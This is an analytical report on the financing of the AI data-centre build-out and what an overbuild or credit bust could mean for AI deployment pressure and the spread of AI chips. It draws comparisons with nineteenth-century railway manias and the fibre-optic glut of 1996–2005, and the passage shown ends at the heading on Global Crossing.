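# What an AI compute overbuild and bust would mean for deployment pressure and proliferation

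## The AI computing build-out and what a bust would be

The AI computing build-out is the worldwide construction of data centres for AI chips since about 2023. An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. Developers use the chips to train models and then to run them for users. Firms that own no chips rent them, usually by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour.

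Builders are borrowing a growing share of the money they spend, and lenders will be repaid only if AI services earn far more than they do today. If revenue disappoints, or if lenders lose patience first, some builders will fail and their equipment will change hands. These failures would affect AI safety. An AI company short of cash has a reason to release a system sooner and test it less, and chips sold for a fraction of their cost may reach people who take fewer precautions than the present owners. No such bust had happened by December 2026. AI chips were scarce and their rents had risen, but credit had tightened for the weaker builders.

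### Who builds, and how much they spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, four American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies), do most of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their quarterly statements. They spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole of 2026 total between $720 billion and $740 billion, with Amazon's the highest at $220 billion. The rounder figure of $750 billion, which *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) takes from Bloomberg, is slightly above the companies' current forecasts. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

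Besides the hyperscalers, the build-out includes newer companies called neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best known, and its largest customers include Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic shape the build-out mostly as buyers, through contracts for future computing power worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the labs' suppliers could not raise money without a financially strong tenant. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes labs that had no public credit rating as in effect renting the hyperscalers' creditworthiness.

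He also puts the cost of an AI training campus that draws 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, at about $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion of that and the power connection for another $0.4 billion. The remaining $5.6 billion, about two-thirds, goes on chips, servers and networking, which age fastest.

Comparisons with earlier booms depend heavily on the measure used. Van Nieuwerburgh compares average yearly investment over each boom with US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. A chart in Parekh (2026), from the AI industry newsletter *AI*, compares peaks instead.

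| Boom in the United States | Average share of GDP (Van Nieuwerburgh) | Peak share of GDP (Parekh) |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | not given |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% |
| AI | 2.8% (projected, 2025–2032) | 3.6% |

For railways and electrification, the peak is lower than the average, so the two columns must count different things. AI is above railways in both, but its average is a projection. Van Nieuwerburgh takes 200 gigawatts of announced and planned American capacity, prices it at the same cost per megawatt as the 200-megawatt campus, and gets $8.2 trillion over eight years. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein think only about 35 per cent of the planned American pipeline is credible. If that proportion held for the 200 gigawatts, the AI average would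 drop to about 1 per cent of GDP, close to electrification. The 2026 spending figure is more certain. The four companies' forecasts add up to a little over 2 per cent of US GDP, though some of the money goes abroad.

### Who lends

Hyperscalers used to pay for nearly all of this from their own cash flow, and they still pay for much of it that way, but borrowing has grown quickly. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first examined this borrowing closely in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The share of such debt in the bonds issued by highly rated non-financial companies rose from under 6 per cent to about 31 per cent.

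Another $3 trillion or more in commitments doesn't appear as debt. The Fed counted over $1 trillion of leases that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have signed but that have not yet begun. It counted a further $2 trillion or more of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, in which a customer agrees to pay for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. These are maximum sums, with no discount for payments due years from now, and the Fed warns against comparing them directly with debt. Developers borrow against these commitments, so a small company with Microsoft as a tenant on a fifteen-year lease can get a loan that it couldn't get on its own.

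Chip makers provide some of the guarantees. As EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains, a chip maker may guarantee the resale value of chips that a buyer has pledged as collateral, which the lender can seize if the buyer doesn't repay. If the resale price then collapses, the chip maker bears part of the loss. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier slices of the developers' debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the whole chain, including the technology companies themselves.

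### Why a glut lowers prices before it shuts anything down

An overbuild exists when there is more capacity than customers will use at prices that repay what it cost. Even sensible builders can produce one because they have to commit money years before they learn what demand will be, and larger projects mean longer waits. The research group Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building an ordinary large data centre one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of spending, since investors would want to see returns before each new step. The spending figures for 2026 show no slowdown yet, so more money now depends on guesses about demand in 2028 and later.

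Prices in an overbuild depend on the distinction between sunk costs and running costs. A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. A running cost is the money needed to keep the equipment working for another hour, mainly for power, the site, repairs and staff.

The 200-megawatt campus shows the gap between them. Suppose its chips and servers earn money for five years and its building and power connection for twenty, electricity costs $70 a megawatt-hour, and staff and repairs cost as much again. The campus then costs roughly $250 million a year to run. To recover the $8.2 billion as well, the owner must take in about another $1.25 billion a year before any interest, or $1.5 billion in all. An owner who received only $400 million a year would lose a great deal of money, but would lose more by shutting down, because the $8.2 billion is already spent and the $400 million more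 than covers the running cost. On these assumptions, rents could fall by about five-sixths before closing made sense. If the running cost were double, they could still fall by 70 per cent.

Bankruptcy does little to change this. A buyer who gets the campus for a tenth of its original cost has the same running costs and none of the old debt, and so has even less reason to turn it off. Take-or-pay contracts have a similar effect, because a tenant who must pay for the capacity anyway is better off subletting it at almost any price than leaving the chips idle.

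An old chip also takes up space and power that a new one could use, which is a reason to retire it while sites are scarce. In the Bloomberg column *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) reports a suggestion from BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that operators could remove older chips from existing data centres to make room for Nvidia's latest. In a glut there would be space and power to spare, so the old chips would keep running.

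### Two kinds of bust

A demand bust is a fall in the price of computing power caused by too few paying users. Because the chips are already in place, their owners compete for the remaining customers, and the price of a GPU-hour immediately drops towards running cost for anyone who wants to rent.

A credit bust is a halt in lending, and it can ruin builders while computing power is still scarce. Construction stops at half-finished sites, and companies that counted on new loans to repay old ones default. Working data centres stay full, though, and rents may even climb because less new capacity arrives. Someone might buy a failed neocloud at a bargain price, but its customers would see no fall in rents because the new owner could charge just as much for its running chips.

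Chips without a working site are an exception. Bryant quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who wrote that there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them." A builder that ran out of credit while holding chips it had no power for might have to sell them for less than they would normally fetch, even while time on working GPUs stayed expensive. The buyers would mostly be companies with spare power, since nobody else could run the chips.

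A demand bust would almost certainly cause a credit bust, because the collateral would lose its value. A credit bust could also cause a demand bust, but more slowly and less certainly. Labs pay for part of their computing power with money from investors, including some of the hyperscalers and chip makers that sell it to them. If that money dried up, labs would have to buy less, and a shortage of computing power could become a surplus.

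### Supply, demand and credit in December 2026

By most forecasts, the shortage will last for some time. Morgan Stanley expects global demand for data-centre capacity to be about 56 gigawatts in 2027, with 51 coming online. For 2028 it expects demand of 86 gigawatts, with 68 coming online, a shortfall of about a fifth. MacCarthy cites these figures alongside an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, that data-centre capacity will double in 2027. Both could be right, since capacity could double and still fall short of demand. Bryant says the rocket company SpaceX, which now also builds data centres, rents out computing capacity "at astronomical rates."

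Credit looks weaker. Worldwide sales of AI-related bonds fell from $113 billion in June to about $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. There were no AI-related sales in the American market for highly rated bonds that month, though Amazon sold £4.25 billion of bonds outside the dollar market. Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause and said it happened because companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, new sites faced political and regulatory resistance, and a sharp rise in interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate. Sales through September still totaled $466 billion, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. A market estimate of $599 billion for the year, in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), fits the rebound that Morgan Stanley predicted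 for the autumn, though the two may not count the same bonds. The Fed's higher total also uses a different definition.

The strain this autumn has fallen mainly on weaker borrowers. Morgan Stanley considers the strongest hyperscalers largely insensitive to interest rates, since they hold more cash than debt. But one of CoreWeave's bonds fell to a price that signals serious doubt about repayment. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, needs $174 billion of capital to deliver on its contracts. It has yet to complete a data centre, and its planned share sale is on hold. The head of the neocloud Nebius says it has raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion that its plans require. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) found that in September buyers were wary of AI-related bonds but bid keenly for those of banks and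 industrial firms. If these are the first signs of a bust, it is a credit bust.

Projects are also being cancelled, $260 billion worth in 2026 by the news service Heatmap's count. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects in trouble, a figure that the *Financial Times* published in October and others have repeated loosely. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, describes all 47 as falling through, but Parekh's fuller account of the *Financial Times* article describes them as "delayed, withdrawn or blocked." Some of the lost projects were never real, because developers had filed the same power request with several utilities. Each cancellation also removes capacity that might later have been surplus, so a wave of them makes a credit bust look nearer but a glut look further off.

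### The dispute over whether there is an overbuild

MacCarthy accepts that there is a shortage but argues that it is temporary, because investors each seek the best return, nobody adds up the total, and more data centres get built than customers can pay for, as happened with railways and internet cable. The trade-press analyst Dave Vellante makes a more exact version of this argument in SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026). He argues that the boom can end without AI failing, if supply and financial commitments outgrow paying demand. In the meantime, shortages of memory chips, power and sites hide the problem, because buyers with no alternative will pay whatever sellers ask. On that view, today's high rents are poor evidence about the market in 2029.

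Bain, a consultancy, estimated in 2025 that the industry would need to build $500 billion of data centres a year, that paying for them would take $2 trillion in yearly revenue, and that revenue would fall about $800 billion short. The four largest spenders have already passed the $500 billion figure. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites the Bain estimate alongside 2025 surveys in which large firms' use of AI seemed to have levelled off. The argument based on those surveys has not held up.

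MacCarthy himself reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier, and that consumers' spending on AI has more than tripled in a year, to about $40 billion. He also reports that Google's systems processed 9.7 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text by which the industry measures use) a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion a month two years later, about 330 times as many. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also found strong demand, alongside enormous spending, in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Parekh thinks the build-out will go ahead, but more slowly and with more careful financing. Some of the experts Bryant refers to think the bottlenecks help, since they stop capacity from running ahead of demand.

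Token counts are the weakest of this evidence, because Google's total includes free services, and tokens that nobody pays for don't help repay loans. Revenue is better evidence, but $40 billion from consumers and $16.3 billion in six months at one leading lab are still small compared with $730 billion of spending in a single year, and would have to keep growing very fast. Morgan Stanley expects six large companies to spend about $1.4 trillion in 2027, well above other analysts' forecasts of $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion, and much of what that money buys will start operating in 2028 or later. A demand bust before 2028 looks unlikely on present figures. Beyond that, pessimists are extrapolating from railways and fibre, and optimists from two or three years of extraordinary growth.

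### Three questions to ask of any bust

The first question is what the equipment would sell for and who would buy it. In some past gluts, industry outsiders bought the assets for very little, and in others the strongest surviving companies did.

Deployment pressure is the financial or competitive push to release an AI system sooner, more widely or with fewer checks. It can arise whether computing power is cheap or expensive. A credit bust could leave a lab desperate for revenue while it still paid high rents for computing power, and a demand bust could lower those rents but leave the lab with too few customers. Research in older industries can help answer whether companies short of money cut back on safety.

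The last question is whether a bust would increase proliferation (the spread of powerful AI, or the means to build and run it, to more actors). Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, doubts that a fire sale of chips would help newcomers much. AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years, whereas the fibre that newcomers bought cheaply after 2000 lasted for decades. The established tech giants could also easily afford newer chips than the ones on sale. But his argument is about competing with those giants, which a group doesn't have to do if it wants to run a model someone else has trained, or to strip out its safeguards. Three-year-old chips might be good enough for that.

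## Railway booms in Britain and the United States

Private investors overbuilt railways on a comparable scale in Britain in the 1840s and in the United States during the booms that ended with the financial panics of 1873 and 1893. In both countries most of the track kept carrying trains after its owners lost their money, so railways give some evidence about who ends up with the equipment after an overbuild and what happens to the price of using it.

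The British boom, the Railway Mania, was larger relative to the economy than the American one. Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) puts railway investment at its 1847 peak at about £44 million, or 7.3 per cent of British GDP. That is about twice the peak share for AI in Parekh's chart. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

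### Shares on deposit

A British railway company needed Parliament's approval to force landowners to sell, then several years of construction before it earned anything. It sold shares on deposit, meaning the buyer paid a small sum at once and had to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction required. Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, collected the prices of every railway share listed in London from 1843 to 1850. By the end of 1845 investors had promised £158 million to 186 new companies and had paid £15.6 million, enough to finish about 18 of them. The unpaid remainder exceeded a quarter of annual GDP.

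Subscribers paid only a deposit up front, which magnified their gains. In 1845, people who subscribed to a new company and sold on the first day of trading roughly doubled their money on average. They would have made about 7 per cent if they had owed the full price at once. Calls for further payments followed, mostly between 1846 and 1848, and many shareholders had to sell some of their shares to keep up the payments on others. Campbell studied 971 calls and found that shares fell by almost 10 per cent relative to the rest of the railway market in the week of a call, though part of the loss was temporary.

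The table, from Odlyzko's figures, shows how far construction lagged behind enthusiasm.

| Year | Miles approved by Parliament | Miles open | Investment (£ million) | Railway revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 8.4 |
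| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 33.1 | 9.8 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 13.1 | 12.7 |

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but track openings didn't peak until 1848. Even the panic of October 1847, which came close to bringing down the British financial system, had little effect on railway spending. This was partly because investors paid for their shares in installments, known as calls, and a company could sue shareholders who stopped paying or confiscate their shares. AI data center developers have weaker protection, because a hyperscaler's lease normally obliges it to pay only once the building is ready. That doesn't help a developer who loses access to loans during construction.

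Parliament approved 9,768 miles between 1844 and 1848, and the network grew by about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852. Nearly half of the approved mileage had therefore not opened by then. (Odlyzko's own estimate, that companies built about 60 per cent, seems to include the 2,000 miles that were already running.)

### What the forecasts got wrong

Construction cost about 50 per cent more than promoters had said. Revenue was 30 to 40 per cent below forecast, and running costs took half of it instead of the expected 40 per cent. These errors compounded. For example, a line expected to cost £100 and earn £7 a year, about the return in the official projections, needed revenue of about £11.70 if running costs took 40 per cent. If it instead cost £150, took in 35 per cent less revenue (£7.60) and spent half of that on running costs, it earned £3.80, or 2.5 per cent of the money invested.

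Some lines did worse, such as the East Anglian Railway, whose promoters expected to spend £8,786 a mile and collect £1,070 a mile each year. It cost £18,342 a mile and was still taking only £687 a mile in 1855 (Odlyzko, 2012, *The Railway Mania*). Odlyzko argues that fraud had little to do with such results. George Hudson, the best-known railway magnate of the day, did falsify accounts, but that only hid the poor profits for a time.

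In Britain, professional forecasters called traffic takers estimated a line's revenue from the existing traffic on nearby roads and canals. Their methods had worked well in the smaller boom of the 1830s, and they produced the 7 per cent forecast, which investors thought too cautious. Investors' combined plans implied that railway revenue would rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by the early 1850s, but in 1852 it was £15 million. Investors were right about the technology in the long run, but most could not wait that long. The network eventually reached about 24,000 miles, and revenue passed £109 million in 1905.

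Investors had also learned from the boom of the 1830s to ignore sceptics. Railway share prices had slumped during construction, then recovered once the lines opened and paid dividends. When prices fell again after 1845, many shareholders assumed that this slump would be temporary too.

Economic historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko thinks that by the middle of 1846 investors could have used simple arithmetic on public figures to work out that the industry as a whole could not earn what its shareholders expected. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges them less harshly. He compared established railways with 22 large companies in other industries, week by week. Once he allowed for the dividends each company paid over the following two years, railway shares no longer looked overpriced in any week. When he allowed for six years of dividends,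 they looked overpriced again. He concludes that investors could see about two years ahead but no further.

The test uses the dividends that companies later paid, so it shows that prices were consistent with good short-term foresight, but not that investors had it. Either way, the prices of 1845 were a poor guide to 1849.

### Why the trains kept running

In *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, published by Transformer, Odlyzko says that "hardly any of the lines that were built were left unused," because revenue covered running expenses. The construction money had already been spent and couldn't be recovered by closing. Running costs took about half of revenue, so the average line could have lost up to about half of its income before closing made sense.

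Companies finished half-built lines for much the same reason. Shareholders had already spent so much that they would rather pay for the rest and earn a little than stop and get nothing. In 1850, when hardly anyone was still enthusiastic, companies invested £13 million, as much as in 1845.

AI data centres have more room to cut prices than railways did. Railway promoters expected running costs to take 40 per cent of the income they needed. For the 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh costed, the share is roughly a sixth, even before interest. A railway also had a partial monopoly on its route, whereas customers can send much AI work to whichever data centre is cheapest.

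Ordinary shareholders bore most of the British losses. The main index of railway shares fell by 64 per cent between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, originally £50 each, had reached £120 and then fallen to £20. Average dividends at the established companies rose from 4.4 per cent in 1843 to 7.3 per cent in 1847, then dropped to 2.9 per cent by the end of 1850. On Campbell's figures, shares in those companies returned about 7 per cent in total from the start of 1843 to the end of 1850, including dividends, compared with 57 per cent for other large companies.

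Bondholders did well in almost all cases, and so did holders of preference shares, which receive dividends before ordinary shares. The owners of smaller lines that bigger companies had bought or leased at boom-time prices also gained. Passengers and manufacturers got a national network that they had not paid for.

Few outsiders bought railways cheaply. Mergers throughout the period reduced the 64 companies listed at the start of 1843 to 25 by the end of 1850. New companies had joined the list in the meantime, but the old ones had become far larger.

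### Receivers and rate wars in the United States

American railways depended more on bonds, so a halt in lending could ruin them quickly. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds to build the Northern Pacific, a line to the Pacific coast. The crisis began as a credit bust, in the terms used for AI, and a long depression followed. The historian Margaret O'Mara, also speaking to Transformer, said that the way AI companies now invest in one another recalls the American railway boom.

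When a railway could not pay its bondholders, a court appointed a receiver, a manager who answered to the judge and kept the trains running while the creditors negotiated. The panic of 1893 put many railways in receivership. By December, railways in receivership had 24 per cent of the country's mileage and 22 per cent of its railway capital, according to the business weekly Bradstreet's. Daggett (1908) counted more than 27,000 miles that courts had taken over in 1893 alone, and 40,503 miles sold in foreclosure between 1894 and 1898.

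A railway in receivership had an advantage over solvent competitors because it could stop paying interest. Suppose two lines connect the same cities, and each takes in $10 million a year, spends $6 million running its trains and owes $3 million in interest. The solvent line can cut its rates by 10 per cent before it starts to miss interest payments. If the other line is in receivership and pays no interest, it can cut rates by 40 per cent and still cover its running costs. The solvent line must then either lose the traffic or match the cut, which may put it into receivership too.

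Courts strengthened this advantage by letting receivers take out new loans that ranked ahead of existing mortgages. This allowed a bankrupt railway to raise money that no lender would otherwise have risked (Tufano 1997, *Business Failure, Judicial Intervention, and Financial Innovation*).

The West Shore line ran up the Hudson valley on the opposite bank from the New York Central, and the two railways cut fares against each other. The West Shore went into receivership in 1884, but the rate war continued until 1885, when the banker J. P. Morgan arranged for the New York Central to lease the West Shore. Solvent railways fought rate wars too, so receivership can't have been the only cause. Railways also tried to agree on rates but kept breaking the agreements, and in 1887 Congress banned the pools in which they shared traffic or revenue. Merging was one of the few ways left to stop the price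 cutting.

Receivership often gave railways only temporary relief from debt. *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory* (Lubben, 2004) studied the largest American railways, about half of which went through receivership between 1890 and the country's entry into the First World War. Because a reorganisation needed the creditors' consent, it usually reduced debts only modestly. Railways that had been through receivership failed again after the war at more than twice the rate of the others. Weak railways were more likely to enter receivership, so the comparison may make receivership look less effective than it was. Still, it suggests that a bankrupt railway was most dangerous to its competitors while it was in court, and less so once it had emerged with most of its old debts.

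### Who ended up in control

Judges readily accepted that a railway was worth more whole than in pieces, and they stopped creditors with a claim on one stretch of track from seizing and selling it. The buyer at a foreclosure sale was usually a committee acting for the line's own creditors and shareholders. The Memphis & Little Rock went through three foreclosures and kept nearly the same name after each one.

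Shareholders of the reorganised company then handed their votes to a few trustees, in what was called a voting trust, for some years and often until the company was covering its costs. Tufano lists Morgan himself as a trustee of several railways, including the Southern, the Erie, the Northern Pacific and the Chesapeake and Ohio. By the early 1900s a handful of groups controlled most American railway mileage.

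Bankers presented this as a rescue of bondholders from dishonest managers. According to a summary of a new history of these reorganisations on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2026) blog, that story was Morgan's own framing, and later writers accepted it too readily. Lubben's data partly support this criticism, since Morgan's involvement made little difference to whether a railway got into trouble again.

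Railway ownership became more concentrated, but farmers who owned no track could still ship grain at rate-war prices. An AI bust could likewise leave fewer owners of computing power and still make it cheaper to rent, at least until the survivors were strong enough to raise prices. The time between failure and consolidation might matter most for safety, because a receiver running a failed company needs any customer who covers running costs and has little reason to turn away careless ones.

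### Tracks, steel plants and chips

People who expect a bust to leave something useful behind often rely on the work of Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London who has described five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century. As Nesta, a British innovation foundation, summarizes her theory, each major technology goes through a cycle of 50 to 60 years, from growth to boom, bust and then maturity. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) applies the theory to the present boom.

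Perez herself doesn't think AI data centres fit the railway part of this pattern. She told Transformer that infrastructure opens markets to people who could not reach them before, as canals, railways and the telegraph did. A data centre is production capacity, "the equivalent of very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants," and its output is sold over the existing internet.

Her argument covers what a data centre does but not how long it lasts. Steel plants and dams can work for decades, and a glut of steelmaking capacity makes steel cheap. Cheap output may matter as much as a new network in determining who could afford to run AI models after a bust.

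Another objection is that AI data centres may not last as long as railways. Rails and sleepers need replacing from time to time, but a continuous strip of land between two cities keeps its value for a century or more. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School expects data centres built for AI training to have a shelf life of perhaps three to five years, and he doubts that they would suit other work. Their processors are no good for storage, and many of the sites are far from users because builders went where land and power were cheap.

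The point about distance looks weaker than the rest. A reader commenting on the Transformer article noted that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took around half a second to begin a reply. For most uses, nobody would notice the added delay.

The stronger reply is that the site outlasts the chips. According to Social Europe's *Europe's AI revolution runs on public infrastructure*, grid capacity is the main bottleneck for new data centres in Europe, so a plot with a working connection could be valuable long after the first chips had gone. O'Mara likewise thinks the buildings "will be worth something to someone." But the building and power connection are only about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. A buyer who wanted to use the site for AI again would have to spend roughly the other two-thirds on new equipment,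 and few companies outside the hyperscalers could afford to.

An AI bust could scatter ownership of chips in a way that the railway busts did not scatter track. American judges kept insolvent railways whole partly because a few miles of track were worth little on their own. A thousand GPUs are useful to anyone with the power and cooling to run them, so a lender that seizes them can sell them in small lots. Large clusters are worth more intact for training the biggest models, which gives sellers some reason to keep them together, but sellers might still split them up if the best offers came from several smaller buyers.

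## The fibre-optic glut of 1996 to 2005

In the late 1990s telephone and internet companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers could use. They paid for it with borrowed money and new shares, and from 2001 many of them went bankrupt. Their creditors sold to outsiders more often than American railway creditors, who had mostly kept control of the lines they financed. The fibre sometimes sold for a few cents per dollar of construction cost, and several of the buyers came from Asia. The US government also had a say in who could buy one of the networks, Global Crossing.

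### Doubling every 100 days

Builders and investors believed that internet traffic doubled about every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. According to *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of American bandwidth, the US Commerce Department published the claim in April 1998 and credited it to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that with such growth, American fibre supply could not meet demand for years.

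Internet traffic did double about every three months, but only in 1995 and 1996. After that it went back to roughly doubling each year. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, showed in *Internet growth* that the faster rate could not have lasted. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million times. Even with 500 million users, a generous count, traffic would have averaged 1.5 million bits a second per user, day and night. Most users had modems that managed 28,000 bits a second at best, and they typically connected for less than an hour a day.

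The table compares the claim with Odlyzko's traffic estimates from *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*. The last column applies the claimed rate to the 1996 figure.

| End of year | Estimated traffic on US internet backbones (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
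| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000 the claim was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because people confused capacity with traffic. Odlyzko (2010) explains in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, that UUNET's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network, but listeners took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. Even a correct figure for the internet would have misled anyone who applied it to all long-distance lines, because the internet used only a small part of total bandwidth and telephone traffic was growing by about 10 per cent a year.

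Many engineers knew the claim was false. Odlyzko had asked members of the list what they believed during the boom, and his summary of the replies describes veterans at large companies who were sure of this by the late 1990s but didn't discuss it in public. Some felt it would be disloyal to contradict a colleague in front of outsiders. Genuity, a smaller carrier, feared that if it reported slower growth people would think it was losing market share. The claim was also useful inside companies, since managers looked less closely at expansion plans when they thought the internet was growing extremely fast.

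Odlyzko saw this at AT&T at the end of 2000. Managers of its internet service had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, and some customers asked why AT&T's own researchers put the figure at twofold. AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was shrinking by more than half each year by the managers' figure and doubling by the researchers'. Odlyzko persuaded the managers that it was doubling, and many of them seemed disappointed, because a shrinking share had been a good argument for a bigger budget.

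Google's token counts have some of the same weakness as a guide to AI use, since they describe activity on one company's own systems.

### The money and the dark fibre

Noam, in *The Fundamental Volatility of the Digital Economy*, puts the telecom investment boom at $1.3 trillion, much of it borrowed. American telecom companies alone borrowed more than $320 billion between 1999 and 2001. Capital spending in the United States rose by 29 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001, more than tripling. Stock market analysts judged companies partly by how much fibre they owned, and companies that built more could more easily raise money to keep building.

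Regulation and new technology also contributed. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competitors. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom makes sense only in light of these changes, which made market forecasts highly uncertain. The lack of a settled forecast helps explain why so many people accepted a false number. New companies also needed little besides capital to enter. In Washington, D.C., so many of them dug up the same streets that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching, according to Gerena's account of the region's telecom industry.

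*Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future* (Gabriel, 2002) estimates that by June 2002 only 2 to 5 per cent of American fibre was lit, meaning connected to equipment and carrying traffic. Gabriel, an economist at the federal agency that insures bank deposits, warned against treating all the unlit fibre as surplus bandwidth. Putting cable in the ground accounted for only about 5 per cent of the cost of a working link, and the equipment at each end for most of the rest, so a company with an open trench had good reason to lay more cable than it needed.

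Low use of the lit fibre was also partly normal. *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (Odlyzko, 2003) reports that working internet backbones ran at 10 to 15 per cent of capacity, and attributes this to fast growth, uneven use and equipment that comes only in large sizes. The trade magazine Laser Focus World gives a similar range of 5 to 15 per cent, and attributes the slack partly to spare lines for emergencies and partly to the number of competing carriers and growth that never came.

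Better equipment made the surplus much larger. Carriers had learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of American long-distance fibre grew about fivefold, and the amount each fibre could carry grew about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore rose some 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold. Better software could similarly add capacity to AI data centres that are already running, by getting the same work out of fewer chips.

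Spare fibre was the cheap part of a network, whereas chips and the equipment around them are the expensive part of an AI campus, so idle chips would be a far more expensive mistake than dark fibre. Idle chips would also be ready to use, so they could push prices down without the further investment that dark fibre needed.

### Prices and bankruptcies

The research firm TeleGeography found that prices for capacity between major American and European cities fell by about 70 per cent a year for three years (Mark, 2002, *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*), a total fall of about 97 per cent. The annual price of a 155-megabit-per-second circuit between New York and Los Angeles fell from $1.8 million in 2000 to less than $150,000 in early 2002. The cost of adding bandwidth, as distinct from its price, also fell, by about 54 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001 according to Noam's figure.

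Prices also varied between sellers, and the highest price for a circuit was often four times the lowest. TeleGeography analyst Stephan Beckert thought supply and demand no longer set prices, which were "driven by short-term costs, and by the fear of bankruptcy court." A company that needed cash to make its next interest payment would take almost any offer.

A transatlantic cable that belonged to the Canadian company 360networks cost $850 million to build and $10 million a year to run. It sold for $18 million, about 2 per cent of its construction cost. If the cable had 15 years of use left, an owner who had paid the full cost would need about $67 million a year to cover construction and running costs, before interest, while the new owner would need about $11 million. The new owner could charge a sixth of the original owner's price and still break even, much as a new owner could on the 200-megawatt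 AI campus. Traffic was also too low to fill the available capacity. Odlyzko puts the cable's lit capacity at 192 billion bits a second and the average internet traffic across the whole Atlantic at 70 billion.

Gabriel lists Winstar, Teligent, PSINet, 360networks, McLeodUSA, Williams Communications and Global Crossing among the bankruptcies by mid-2002. Telecom companies accounted for 13 per cent of the value of all corporate bond defaults in 2000 and 26 per cent in 2001, more than any other industry. New orders for communications equipment fell from $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001, and equipment makers ended up using about 55 per cent of their manufacturing capacity.

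### Global Crossing

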